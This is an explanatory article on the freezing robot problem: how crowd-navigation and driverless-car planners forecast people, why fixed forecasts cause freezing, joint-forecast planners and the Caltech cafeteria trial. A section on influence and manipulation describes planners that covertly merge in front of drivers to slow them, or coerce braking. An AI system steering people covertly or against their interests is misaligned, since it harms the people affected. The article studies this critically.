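# The freezing robot problem and planners that ignore their influence on people

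## How robots predict people and plan around them

The freezing robot problem is a failure of motion planning in which a robot moving among people predicts where they will go, judges every path forward unsafe, and stops or takes a long detour, even though the people would have made room for it. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010), a conference paper on dense crowds, named the problem. Driverless cars have a version of it too. The usual solution is to give the robot a model of how people respond to it. The robot can then also choose its movements to get a particular response, which raises concerns about manipulation that are more familiar from advertising and social media.

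*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) applied the term "freezing" to needless manoeuvres as well as to standing still. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder can send a robot round the whole group, even if they would have let it through. In one run in a Caltech dining hall, the robot swung so wide to make way for people that it hit the wall, while the diners passed between one another. A robot that creeps forward because any longer step looks unsafe is also freezing, but one that halts because there really is no room is not.

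### The plan-and-replan loop

Most robots that work near people repeat some version of the same loop. Sensors detect where people are and how they have just been moving. A predictor uses this to forecast their movement over the next few seconds. A planner scores candidate paths for the robot against the forecast and picks the best one. The robot follows only the first part of that path, then takes new observations and plans again. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning because the end of the plan keeps moving ahead as the robot does.

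The cost is usually a weighted sum. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, add up the squared distance to the robot's goal, a penalty for entering anyone's personal space and a penalty for leaving the permitted area. Since nobody knows exactly what people will do, a planner can average the cost over the possibilities. In Trautman's notation the expected cost of a robot path f_R is

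J(f_R | z) = ∫ c(f_R, f) p(f | z) df

Here z stands for the observations so far, f for the future paths of all the people, and c for the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. The term p(f | z) is the forecast, and most of what follows depends on it.

For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of two floor-cleaning robots at a large European airport. One robot swept the area around a closed gate without trouble until a plane's passengers came through. It then got stuck in the stream of people behind a luggage trolley, and a supervisor had to drive it away by hand. In another clip, a robot headed for a gap in a café queue, and the people there stepped apart to let it pass. It stopped, wiggled, and stayed put while one of them widened the gap further, then went round the far side, where a third person had to get out of its way.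 Video alone cannot establish what forecast the robot was using, but a planner whose forecast did not account for people making room could easily behave like this.

A self-driving car may have to change lanes to reach its exit. The planner in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) starts with candidate trajectories that stay in the current lane, combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three sideways offsets of up to a metre. It then adds candidates that move into the other lanes on the route. The simpler planner it builds on assumes that every other vehicle keeps its current velocity. If the next lane is dense, the car behind any gap never slows down in that planner's forecast, so every lane change ends in a collision or a near miss. A human driver would signal, edge over and expect the car behind to slow down.

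Replanning helps a little, because if the driver behind happens to slow down, the robot's next observations will include it. But the robot is waiting for the driver to react to a move it hasn't made.

### Three kinds of forecast

A fixed forecast, p(f | z), gives the probability of people's paths f given the observations z, and it stays the same whatever the robot plans to do. It can be as crude as assuming that everyone stands still or keeps walking at constant velocity, though Stratton and colleagues note that constant velocity has matched the best learned predictors on standard benchmarks. A fixed forecast can also be elaborate. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, contrasts "marginal" prediction, which multiplies separate forecasts p(s₁)p(s₂)…p(sₙ) for the n vehicles, with "joint" prediction p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), which ties their futures together. Even a joint forecast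 that takes in the robot's past motion is fixed if the robot's planned path has no effect on it.

A joint forecast, p(f_R, f | z), is a single distribution over the robot's path f_R and the people's paths f, given the observations z. It models the robot as another pedestrian and gives high probability to combinations of paths in which the robot and the people all make a little room for each other. To plan, Trautman's robot finds the most probable combination and follows its own path in it.

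A conditional forecast, p(f | z, f_R), predicts people's paths given a particular robot plan. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) phrase the problem for a driverless car as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

Some invented numbers show how the three fit together. Suppose that the driver behind opens a gap 80% of the time if a car starts to merge and 10% of the time if it does not, and that cars in this position start to merge one time in ten. The conditional forecast for merging is then 80%. The joint forecast gives 8% to "merges and gets a gap", 2% to "merges and gets none", 9% to "stays and a gap opens anyway" and 81% to "stays, no gap". The fixed forecast adds up the cases with a gap and arrives at 17%, for every plan. In symbols,

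p(f | z) = ∫ p(f | z, f_R) p(f_R | z) df_R

so a fixed forecast of this sort blends together people's responses to everything that the robot might do. A planner that reads 17% will stay in its lane, even though merging would have worked four times out of five.

The choice of forecast also determines who has priority. According to Trautman, a fixed forecast gives priority to people, a conditional forecast gives it to the robot, and a joint forecast treats them as equals. Trautman rejected conditional forecasts for crowds, arguing that they assume everyone will give way and so produce an obnoxious and possibly dangerous robot. That objection seems too broad, because a conditional forecast can also predict that people will not give way. The danger comes from a model that overestimates how much they will.

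*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) describes one way this happens. In recorded traffic, a driver who speeds into a gap has often done so because the other car was already yielding. A model trained on such records learns the correlation and predicts yielding whenever it is given an aggressive plan, as if the other driver knew the plan in advance. In the paper's toy example, a human-driven car travelling at 8 metres per second and a robot car travelling at 5 are each 15 metres from a crossing point, and the robot accelerates hard. In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When Tang and colleagues simulated the robot carrying out the plan, the human sometimes did not yield, and otherwise braked much later than forecast. A planner needs p(f | z, do(f_R)), where "do" means that the robot's path is imposed from outside and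 other drivers learn of it only as it unfolds.

According to Distelzweig and colleagues, most driving systems still forecast first and plan afterwards, which can make them overly conservative. *Driving is a Game* (2025) makes the same point and adds that joint prediction and planning methods often assume that others will comply, and so become overconfident.

### What counts as influence, and as manipulation

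A robot influences people when they move or decide differently because of it. Tolstaya and colleagues quantify this influence as the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the conditional forecast for a plan and the forecast made without that plan. With the invented figures above, merging scores about 0.95 and staying in lane about 0.02. The score measures predicted influence, so if a model overestimates people's responses, the score will be too high.

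Some definitions of influence require the robot to benefit. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), a robot's behaviour counts as influential if the human departs from their baseline behaviour and the robot earns more reward than before. By that definition, the cleaning robot in the café queue influenced no one, because it gained nothing from making people move. When studying manipulation, it is better to consider the robot's effect on people separately from any benefit to the robot.

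Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the many definitions of manipulation by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if influencing the person raises its reward in training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, which does not imply that it has a mind. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues had recommender systems and language models in mind, but the criteria also apply to a car that edges towards a slightly short gap because its model predicts that the driver behind will slow down.

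If the planner's cost function is treated as its reward, that nudge meets the incentive criterion, because the car reaches its exit sooner if the other driver slows. It almost automatically meets the intent criterion, since the planner compared its options by how the driver would respond to each. It is mostly not covert, because the driver can see the drift and the blinking indicator and knows what they are for. Whether it is harmful depends on the test. Carroll and colleagues cite one that counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off on balance without it, and by that test a two-second delay is a very small harm.

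The ordinary nudge is a poor example of manipulation. When it goes wrong, it is more often coercion. Carroll and colleagues call influence that a person is aware of persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if they don't. A car that pushes in so sharply that braking is the only safe choice fits the definition of coercion. A nudge can still be covert, though. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, the planner sometimes had the car merge in front of a human driver to slow that driver down. The driver presumably assumes that the car needs the lane and doesn't realise that the merge is meant to change their speed.

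Wider definitions of manipulation cover far more. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, describes it as influence exerted regardless of people's interests or against them. A planner whose objective has no term for other people's time disregards their interests at every merge, so nearly all of its lane changes would count. Others have proposed calling all intentional influence manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, and that some would be useless if they didn't, such as a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. For robots, a definition between these extremes works best, in which manipulation is influence that a system has an incentive to exert and that works covertly or against the person's interests. There is no formula for how many seconds a person must lose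 before the influence is against their interests.

### Having influence, modelling it, and having an incentive to use it

Whether a robot influences people depends on how they respond to it, whatever its software contains. At the airport, a couple and a mother with her child were walking towards a cleaning robot that would probably have cleared their path if it had kept going. Instead, it halted in front of them. Both groups stopped, waited a few seconds and began to walk round it. The robot then started moving again, and the mother had to pull her child along to get past. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* makes the same point about traffic, where a car's actions affect other drivers "whether the car is aware of it or not".

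A robot models its influence on people if its forecast of what they will do changes with its plan. Tolstaya and colleagues measure this influence by comparing the forecast made with the plan to the one made without it. If the forecast is fixed, the two are the same and the measure is zero for every plan, even though people in the corridor still step aside.

Whether a robot has an incentive to influence people is a separate question. In Carroll and colleagues' causal diagrams, a system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. For the merging car, the path runs from its drift, through the other driver's braking, to its own arrival time. The path can exist even if the system makes no use of it. A robot that predicts people's responses but gets no reward for the time they save it models its influence without having an incentive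 to use it. Conversely, a cleaning robot with no explicit model of people, rewarded for the area it cleans, could learn by trial and error to halt in people's way if halting happened to clear the floor.

Remedies against manipulation act on different parts of this chain. Carroll and colleagues distinguish between removing the incentive to manipulate, for instance by heavily penalising influence, and hiding it. To hide it, designers have the system plan with a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which its outputs have no effect on certain parts of a person's state. A fixed forecast is such a model, because it leaves out any effect of the robot's path on people's paths. Trautman blames this omission for freezing.

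Fixed forecasts and these safety proposals may overlap only partly in what they ignore. The safety proposals focus on what researchers call the delicate state, such as a person's beliefs or moods. Path-specific objectives, for example, count only the effects of an action that don't pass through that state. A fixed forecast leaves out the robot's effect on how people move, such as where they step or when they brake. But a driver brakes because she believes the car is moving into her lane, so on the road it is hard to separate effects on beliefs from effects on movement.

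A robot among people cannot avoid influencing them, but it can be designed without a model of that influence or without an incentive to exert it. Which of the two must be removed to keep the robot from manipulating anyone, and how much mobility would the robot lose as a result?

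## Why a planner with fixed forecasts gets stuck

Explanations of freezing often start with uncertainty. A robot can roughly measure a person's position and walking speed, but a small error in speed becomes a large error in position a few seconds later, and people also turn, slow down and stop. The further ahead the robot looks, the larger the area in which each person might be. In a crowd, these areas merge until they cover all the free floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion" and names it as one cause of freezing. Trautman accepts that forecasts spread out like this, but argues that uncertainty is not the main cause, because a robot that knew everyone's path perfectly would still freeze.

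### How forecasts spread out

Many robots forecast people's movement with a Kalman filter, which keeps a best guess of a person's position and velocity together with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how large the errors are likely to be. Each new observation shrinks Σ. A forecast has no new observations to draw on, so Σ grows at every step:

Σ_{t+1} = A Σ_t Aᵀ + F W Fᵀ

The matrix A moves the guess forward by one step, which turns uncertainty about velocity into uncertainty about position. W is the variance of the person's random accelerations, and F converts those accelerations into changes in position and velocity.

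Suppose the robot knows a person's position with a standard deviation of 0.1 m and their velocity with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s in each direction. Even without random accelerations, the standard deviation of the forecast position after t seconds is √(0.1² + (0.3t)²) metres, or about 0.3 m after one second and 1.5 m after five. If the planner avoids everything within two standard deviations of the forecast position, one person walking down the middle of a corridor 3 m wide blocks its full width in forecasts more than about 2.5 seconds ahead.

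A planner can instead limit the probability of a collision. Du Toit and Burdick (2010), in *Robotic Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, Uncertain Environments*, turn such a limit into a minimum separation, measured relative to the combined uncertainty about the robot and the person. At first, more uncertainty means the robot must keep further away. But their approximation implies that this eventually stops being true, because the chance of hitting one person at a given moment is roughly the robot's area times the probability density of the person being where the robot is, and a very uncertain forecast has a low density everywhere. For a round robot with a radius of 0.5 m and a limit of 1%, the limit no longer rules out any position on account of one person once the combined standard deviation passes about 3.5 m. Large uncertainty therefore blocks the robot only if the planner treats the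 whole region as an obstacle or adds up small risks over many people and moments.

The robot will also see people again before it gets close to them. Du Toit and Burdick found that plans became bolder when the forecast accounted for those future observations. But *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) argues that bounding uncertainty cannot prevent freezing.

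### Freezing with perfect foresight

Trautman's argument starts from the expected cost J(f_R | z), which averages the cost of a robot path f_R over the forecast p(f | z). Now suppose that the robot knows the exact path that each of the n people will take, and call these paths f̄₁ to f̄ₙ. The forecast puts all its probability on them, so there is nothing left to average, and the expected cost is just the cost of the robot's path given theirs:

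J(f_R) = c(f_R, f̄₁, …, f̄ₙ)

The planner has to find a way through whatever space those paths leave free. If one more person enters the room, each robot path costs the same as before, or more if it runs into the newcomer. The cheapest path therefore cannot get any cheaper:

min c(f_R, f̄₁, …, f̄ₙ₊₁) ≥ min c(f_R, f̄₁, …, f̄ₙ)

where both minimums are over the robot's path f_R. The room has a fixed area, so the cheap paths disappear as it fills up. Trautman concludes that the minimum cost grows without bound. That is a bit too strong, since only so many people fit in a room, but for the robot to freeze it is enough that moving costs more than staying put.

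The last step is to put the uncertainty back in. This can lower the cost of a path, although Trautman argues in the thesis that it can only raise the cost, because it spreads people's possible positions over more of the room. Suppose a room has one door, going through it costs 1, and hitting someone in the doorway costs another 10. If the robot knows that someone will be standing there, going through costs 11. If the chance is only 50%, the expected cost falls to 6.

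Trautman and Krause's original paper has a better version, which Trautman and Patel reproduce in their slides. It compares averages over all the ways in which the crowd might move:

E[ min c(f_R, f) ] ≤ min E[ c(f_R, f) ]

The left side of the bound is the average cost when the robot learns everyone's path before choosing its own, and the right side is the average cost when it has to choose first. Suppose a room has two doors and someone is equally likely to block either. A robot that knows which door will be blocked always has a cost of 1, while one that has to guess has an average cost of 6. The bound also holds for a robot that replans as it goes, because it still learns people's paths later than a robot that knew them from the start. If the average cost is too high even with perfect foresight, a better predictor won't make it low enough.

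Better prediction can still help at lower crowd densities, where free paths exist but the robot misses them because its forecasts are too vague. Above some density, Trautman argues, the problem is that the forecast is "agnostic of the navigating robot".

### Three people in a corridor

Three people, each 0.5 m wide, are walking side by side along a corridor 3 m wide. They leave a gap of 0.25 m beside each wall and 0.5 m between neighbours. A robot coming the other way needs 0.9 m, so it can't fit through any of the gaps, even though half the corridor's width is free.

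Predicting the three paths to the centimetre doesn't help the robot, because the gaps are still 0.5 m. If the middle person moves 0.4 m to the right, the gap on their left grows to 0.9 m, but they end up only 0.1 m from the person on the right. It would be more comfortable for two people to share the movement. If the left-hand person moves 0.2 m towards the wall and the middle person moves 0.2 m to the right, the robot gets the same 0.9 m gap, and the middle person stays 0.3 m from the person on the right. Trautman shows tracks of real pedestrians doing much the same for someone walking towards them.

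Under the fixed forecast, even stopping is unsafe here, because the three people keep walking abreast and would walk into a stationary robot or brush past it. The only plan without a conflict is to turn round and leave the corridor ahead of them. *Frozone* (2020), a paper on keeping robots from freezing in crowds, similarly suggests that a robot that gets no cooperation should go back, look for free space and plan again. A planner that treats stopping as safe assumes that people will walk round the robot, a kind of response that its forecast leaves out.

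This can happen even when few people are around. If the three are the only people in a 10 m stretch of the corridor, the density is just 0.1 people per square metre. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) gives an example in which a robot and a single pedestrian approach a door from opposite sides, and the door is wide enough for both. The robot forecasts that the person will go straight through without making room, so it plans an unnecessary detour. Sun and colleagues use "flexibility" for a person's willingness to depart from their preferred path. A planner that forecasts first and plans afterwards in effect assumes that people have no flexibility.

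### A merge with no gap

Suppose a car has to join a lane where traffic is moving at 15 m/s and every gap is 17 m long. The car is 5 m long and needs 10 m clear at each end, so it needs a 25 m gap. If the forecast has every other car holding its speed, every gap will stay 17 m long. The merging car can speed up or slow down to reach a different gap, but each one is 8 m too short.

If the car's own lane runs out and it has to stop, it needs a much larger gap to merge. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s², it takes 7.5 seconds to get back to 15 m/s, and in that time a car approaching from behind at a constant 15 m/s gains 56 m on it. To end up with 10 m behind it, the merging car must start with 66 m behind it, which requires a total gap of about 81 m.

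*Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) points out that dense traffic may have no gap long enough for a merging car unless it gets another driver to cooperate. In the traffic simulated in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019), cars travel at around 5 m/s, some gaps are under 2 m, and where the gap is too short, the car can merge only if another driver yields. In a similar simulation in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), only the model in which the other driver responds to the robot predicted that the driver would yield.

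Still, identical gaps are a worst case. If the gaps followed an exponential distribution with the same 17 m average, about 23% of them would be at least 25 m long, and the car would have to let only a few go by. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) reports that its planner always managed to merge in simulation, even among cars that never yielded, although it took longer in denser traffic. That planner models how other drivers behave, but when no car yields, it has to merge without anyone making room. A car with a fixed forecast should therefore manage on many ordinary roads but get stuck where traffic is both dense and evenly spaced.

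### Whether a high cost stops the robot

The cost of the best available path rises as people fill the space, but whether the robot stops depends on how its designers weigh safety against progress. Stratton and colleagues used a planner that squares the distance to the goal, so a metre of progress counts for more when the robot is far away. Going from 10 m to 9 m reduces the squared distance by 19, while going from 2 m to 1 m reduces it by only 3. The same group of people could therefore stop a robot that has nearly arrived but not one that has just set out.

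With other weights, the robot gets too close to people instead of stopping. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a simulated robot carrying out missions in a factory with up to 50 pedestrians. Above a density of about 0.016 people per square metre, the planner could not find a route that stayed 1.2 m away from everyone, as Trautman's argument predicts, but the robot kept going and passed closer to people. With all 50 pedestrians present, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

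Rigid safety rules make stopping more likely. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) compares several ways of keeping a robot safe in a narrow corridor. With one pedestrian, a planner with a hard constraint, which rules out any path that breaks the safety limit, took 16.8 seconds to get through and came within 0.73 m of the person. A planner that limited the probability of a collision took 7.2 seconds but came within 0.42 m. A control barrier function, which restricts how quickly the robot may approach the safety limit, was the fastest at 6.8 seconds and kept the greatest distance, 0.89 m. With several pedestrians it was again the fastest, but it came within 0.28 m of someone. In closed spaces, when the planner accounted for uncertainty about the pedestrians, the hard constraint either left no feasible path or led to a collision.

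A robot that ignores people completely will not freeze because of them. In Stratton and colleagues' study, the version that did not perceive people reached more goals per second than any version that did, presumably because participants kept out of its way. They had plenty of time to do so, since the robot moved at no more than 0.3 m/s. But they reported more discomfort around this version than around one with a learned predictor.

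The crowd density at which a robot freezes depends on the robot's size, the clearance it requires and the layout of the room. Sun and colleagues cite one result in which performance became three times worse between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot literally froze only at 0.55. A density of 0.55 is more than thirty times that at which the robot in *EvoPlan* had no routes left with 1.2 m of clearance. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities, which makes them hard to compare.

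### When the forecast makes itself true

For the sake of argument, Trautman assumes that people will follow the same paths whatever the robot does, while knowing that this is false for most crowds. Trautman concludes that the planning problem is badly posed, which doesn't mean that the crowd is impassable.

In the corridor, even the meaning of perfect foresight is unclear, because what the people do depends on what the robot does. If the robot turns back early, the three people have no reason to make room, and they walk on abreast as forecast. If it keeps coming and they move apart, the forecast is wrong. The forecasts of a robot that freezes will therefore tend to be accurate. An engineer who checks the predictor against records of the robot's own runs may see very small errors and conclude that prediction is not the problem. But the records contain no cases where the robot went ahead, so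 they can't show what people would have done if it had. The same goes for the merge, where the driver behind has no reason to slow down for a car that stays in its own lane.

People do not always make room. Participants in Stratton and colleagues' 3.5 m square workspace often did not return the robot's cooperation, and a robot facing someone like that is right to wait. A planner with a fixed forecast cannot distinguish that person from one who would step aside.

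### What replanning repairs

Replanning deals with much of the growth in uncertainty because the robot sees everyone again before each new plan. By the time it reaches a place where the forecast was uncertain by 1.5 m, it has a much better idea of where people are.

Replanning also lets the robot use space it did not expect. Suppose the robot rolls slowly towards the three people in the corridor, and the middle one starts to drift sideways at 0.2 m/s. A constant-velocity forecast extends that drift and predicts a 0.9 m gap two seconds after the movement starts. The robot can get through even though the forecast does not model why the person moved.

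A test in *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. One of the planners tested assumed that people would keep a constant velocity, penalized closeness to them, and replanned continually. It used the same forecasting method in two versions of 500 scenes based on recordings of real pedestrians. In one version, the simulated people replayed the recorded paths and did not react to the robot. The robot ran out of time in 15% of the scenes, collided in 9%, and was stationary for 5.6% of all time steps. In the other version, people had the same starting points and destinations but moved out of the way of the robot and each other. The robot then ran out of time in only 2% of scenes, never collided, and was stationary for 1.0% of time steps.

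So a robot with a fixed forecast can often get through if people make room and its planner is willing to go near them. But these results probably make replanning look better than it is. The reactive pedestrians followed a collision-avoidance rule called ORCA. According to *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots, ORCA assumes that each party takes half the responsibility for avoiding the other. Trautman and Patel warn that simulated people tend to be too flexible. One of their methods had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs among recorded pedestrians. Recorded pedestrians are too inflexible, because they had no robot to react to. I expect real crowds to fall somewhere in between.

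Even among reactive pedestrians, the replanning robot was slow, taking 28.3 seconds on average. Zhu and colleagues' own method, which has the robot follow groups of people going the same way, took 19.1 seconds. In a scene with two opposing streams of pedestrians, the replanning robot took the direct route, met an oncoming stream that had been beyond its 5 m sensing range, and got stuck.

A short planning horizon can also keep a robot waiting indefinitely. Suppose a planner looks five seconds ahead and assigns a penalty of 1 to each second of waiting and 20 to squeezing past someone. It compares 5 with 20 and waits, then makes the same comparison a second later. After a minute, the robot has accumulated a penalty of 60 to avoid one of 20, because the planner never counts more than five seconds of waiting at a time.

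Replanning helps the merging car less than it helps the robot in the corridor. A robot rolling towards people is visibly in their way, so they may move apart before it has to stop, even though its forecast did not predict this. The car doesn't block anyone while it stays in its lane, so the driver behind carries on at 15 m/s, and the next round of planning starts from the same 17 m gap.

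## Forecasting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman and Krause proposed to prevent freezing by forecasting the robot and the crowd together, treating the robot as one more member of the crowd. Trautman developed the idea into a working planner and tried it on lunchtime crowds.

### Interacting Gaussian processes

The method begins with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. Each forecast is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole smooth paths. Paths that bend away from a person's present course are less likely than paths that stay close to it. Trautman fitted the parameters that determine these probabilities to tracks of people walking. The method treats a person's destination as if it were an observation of them there at a later time, which narrows the forecast along the whole route. It treats the robot's goal in the same way.

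So far, nothing stops two of these forecasts from running straight through each other. The method therefore multiplies them together with a term that makes close approaches unlikely:

p(f_R, f | z) = (1/Z) ψ(f_R, f) p(f_R | z_R) p(f₁ | z₁) … p(fₙ | zₙ)

As before, f_R is the robot's path, f the paths of the n people and z the observations so far, which z_R and z₁ to zₙ split up by agent. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new term, ψ, is the interaction potential. It is a product with one factor for every pair of agents at every time step:

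1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

In each factor, d is the distance between the two agents, h sets how much room they need, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the potential penalizes closeness. Trautman based h on how close real pedestrians came to one another and chose α between 0.9 and 0.99. With h at 0.5 m and α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the agents are in the same place, 0.40 if they are 0.5 m apart, 0.87 at 1 m and 0.99 at 1.5 m. If they stay 0.5 m apart for three steps, the three factors multiply to about 0.06.

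To find a likely combination of paths, the planner samples one for each agent from the separate forecasts, weights the whole set by ψ, and repeats this many times. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the best combination and then replans.

Suppose a robot and a person are heading straight at each other and need 0.8 m between their paths. If each one's sideways position is normally distributed around the straight-ahead path, the most probable way to create that gap is for each to move aside in proportion to its variance. With equal variances, each moves 0.4 m. If the person's standard deviation is twice the robot's, the person moves 0.64 m and the robot only 0.16 m. So a joint forecast splits the sidestepping equally only if the separate forecasts are equally wide. An engineer who narrows the robot's forecast makes the robot yield less, even without changing ψ.

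The robot's goal matters just as much. In the invented merging example, the most probable joint outcome was "stays, no gap", at 81%, because cars in that position seldom merge. A planner that followed the most probable future would have stayed in its lane. But this car has to reach an exit. If the forecast of its own behavior gives merging a 90% chance, the probability of "merges and gets a gap" rises to 72%, and the car merges.

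A planner of this kind relies on getting people to move. Trautman writes that by modelling cooperation, the robot can "manipulate the responses of the agents" and so create space. "Manipulate" here means changing people's paths, which the robot does openly by rolling towards them. The formula somewhat limits this, because a person's detour lowers the probability of a joint future just as the robot's own detour does. The strength of that limit depends on the forecast. If the planner models people as very flexible, pushing them aside barely lowers the probability.

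### When someone does not give way

Trautman objected that conditional forecasts assume everyone will give way. A planner that uses a joint forecast also relies on people making room, but it can back off if they don't.

In the head-on example, suppose the robot moves its 0.4 m and the person walks straight on. The two paths are still 0.4 m too close, and the next forecast divides that shortfall equally, so the robot moves another 0.2 m. If the person still doesn't move aside, the robot moves 0.1 m more. After three rounds it has moved 0.7 m of the 0.8 m needed. The real planner updates about ten times a second and makes these corrections in much smaller steps, but it similarly ends up giving a stubborn person the right of way. Trautman reports seeing the robot steer around people who would not yield.

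This takes time and space. A robot that expects help at first swerves less than it will need to, and it may run out of room where space is limited. This also doesn't help when someone deliberately blocks the robot. At the start of one run in the dining hall, a patron came up to inspect the robot, which turned on the spot to look for a clear path. The patron realised what it was doing and kept stepping round to stay in front of it.

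### The cafeteria trial

The first test of the joint planner used video filmed above a doorway at ETH Zurich. In ten runs, the planner had the same start and destination as a real pedestrian who had walked through a crowd. The pedestrians' paths averaged 378 pixels, compared with 370 for the joint planner and 403 for a planner with fixed forecasts. But the crowd in the video had opened up for a person, so the test could show only that the planner anticipated the opening, not whether a crowd would open up for a robot.

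Trautman therefore took a robot to Caltech's Chandler dining hall, where it had to cross 6 m of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Its top speed was 0.3 m/s. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the planner considered the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The diners had no instructions, though signs at the doors warned them about the robot. They barely noticed the original version, a low base with a camera on a single arm, once the density passed 0.3 people per square metre. The final version was about the size of a human torso and had a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

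The trial compared two joint planners with a noncooperative one. The basic joint planner assumed one known destination per person. The fuller one used a map of places where diners tended to linger, and considered several possible destinations for each person. The noncooperative planner had the same map and the same potential ψ, but it held every person to their single most likely path. It chose the robot path that maximised

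ψ(f_R, m₁, …, mₙ) p(f_R | z_R)

where m₁ to mₙ are those most likely paths. The main difference between it and the fuller joint planner was therefore whether the forecast allowed people's paths to bend around the robot's.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share unsafe | Share unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 80 | 63% | 63% |
| Basic joint | 89 | 25 | 28% | 42% |
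| Fuller joint | 108 | 21 | 19% | 32% |

The unadjusted shares make the joint planners look safer than they were, because a larger proportion of their runs were in sparse crowds. In the lowest density band, where no planner had an unsafe run, the basic joint planner made 32 of its 89 runs and the noncooperative planner only 11 of its 126. The last column adjusts for this by applying each planner's rate in each density band to the noncooperative planner's mix of densities. After the adjustment, the fuller joint planner was about twice as safe as the noncooperative one, compared with more than three times as safe before it. The adjustment is rough because some bands contain only two or three runs.

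Above about 0.8 people per square metre, the highest densities in the trial, all three planners were unsafe in most runs. The noncooperative planner was unsafe in 15 of 16 runs, the basic joint planner in 11 of 14 and the fuller one in all 5. In the remaining 165 of the trial's 488 runs, the robot was controlled by a simple reactive planner (80 runs) or by a person using a remote control (85 runs). The human drivers also found crowds above 0.8 extremely difficult, but they got through. The thesis counts their runs as safe by definition, so their safety rate was not measured.

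The robot rarely stood still when it froze in the dining hall. The noncooperative planner could not find a safe path through the crowd, so it often sent the robot creeping along the edge of the room, where its steering was not precise enough to keep it off the walls. The joint planners were more likely to take it through the middle, where people made way. The 63% therefore partly reflects the shape of the room. The usable strip of floor was only about 2.5 m wide, and in an open plaza the same detours might have slowed the robot without endangering anyone.

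The biggest weakness is how runs came to count as unsafe. Trautman followed the robot and pressed the stop button if it came within a metre of a person or object and neither seemed to be reacting. Trautman had designed the joint planner and also judged whether each planner was about to crash. Trautman, Ma and colleagues add in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* that the operator, who stayed within a few metres, probably influenced how the crowd behaved. They attempted around 800 runs to collect the 488. I still expect the joint planner to have some real advantage, because the gap between the planners is large and appears across most of the density range, but the exact size of that advantage is uncertain.

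Speed is harder to compare because the times cover only completed runs. The noncooperative planner's 40 completed runs took a respectable time, but it mostly finished when the diners happened to leave a path open. The fuller joint planner was nearly as fast as the human drivers at most densities.

### Better potentials and faster searches

The potential ψ was a guess about how people share space, and later researchers tried to replace it. In *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017), Vemula, Muelling and Oh learned the interaction from recordings of pedestrians. Their model lays a grid over the area around each person, counts the people in each cell, and predicts the person's velocity from those counts and a likely destination. Over longer horizons, it predicted the recorded paths better than a leading alternative. But the people in the recordings were making room for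 each other, and people may treat a robot differently.

Trautman and Patel instead removed the adjustable parameters. They argue that the width of a person's forecast already represents how flexible that person is, so tuning ψ by hand changes that flexibility without evidence. Their version calculates the chance of a collision from the forecasts themselves, which is tidier but relies on the separate forecasts having the right width. They acknowledge that people's flexibility may change during an encounter and that it is unclear how to measure this.

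The number of possible futures was also a problem. If each person could step in only eight directions, five people would have 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible joint futures over ten steps. Drawing 100,000 random combinations still produced long and unsafe routes, probably because independent draws rarely include one in which everyone shifts slightly in the right direction. Trautman and Patel instead start from a few likely paths and adjust them together, which takes about 0.2 seconds per plan.

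### Planning for an equilibrium

In *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation*, Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024) object that a joint forecast assumes everyone shares one objective, as if a central planner were directing the crowd. They instead treat each pedestrian as a separate decision-maker and look for a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own plan. If each plan is a single path, the robot plans as if people will follow exactly the paths it computed for them, which Sun and colleagues consider too assertive. They therefore use mixed strategies, in which each agent's plan is a probability distribution over paths.

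Agent i starts with a distribution p_i′ over the paths it would take if nobody else were there. It then chooses a distribution p_i that minimises

J_i = E[r] + D(p_i ‖ p_i′)

The first term is the expected collision risk with everyone else. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the agent's preferred paths, so it represents the cost of making room. Given everyone else's current distributions, the best reply has a simple form:

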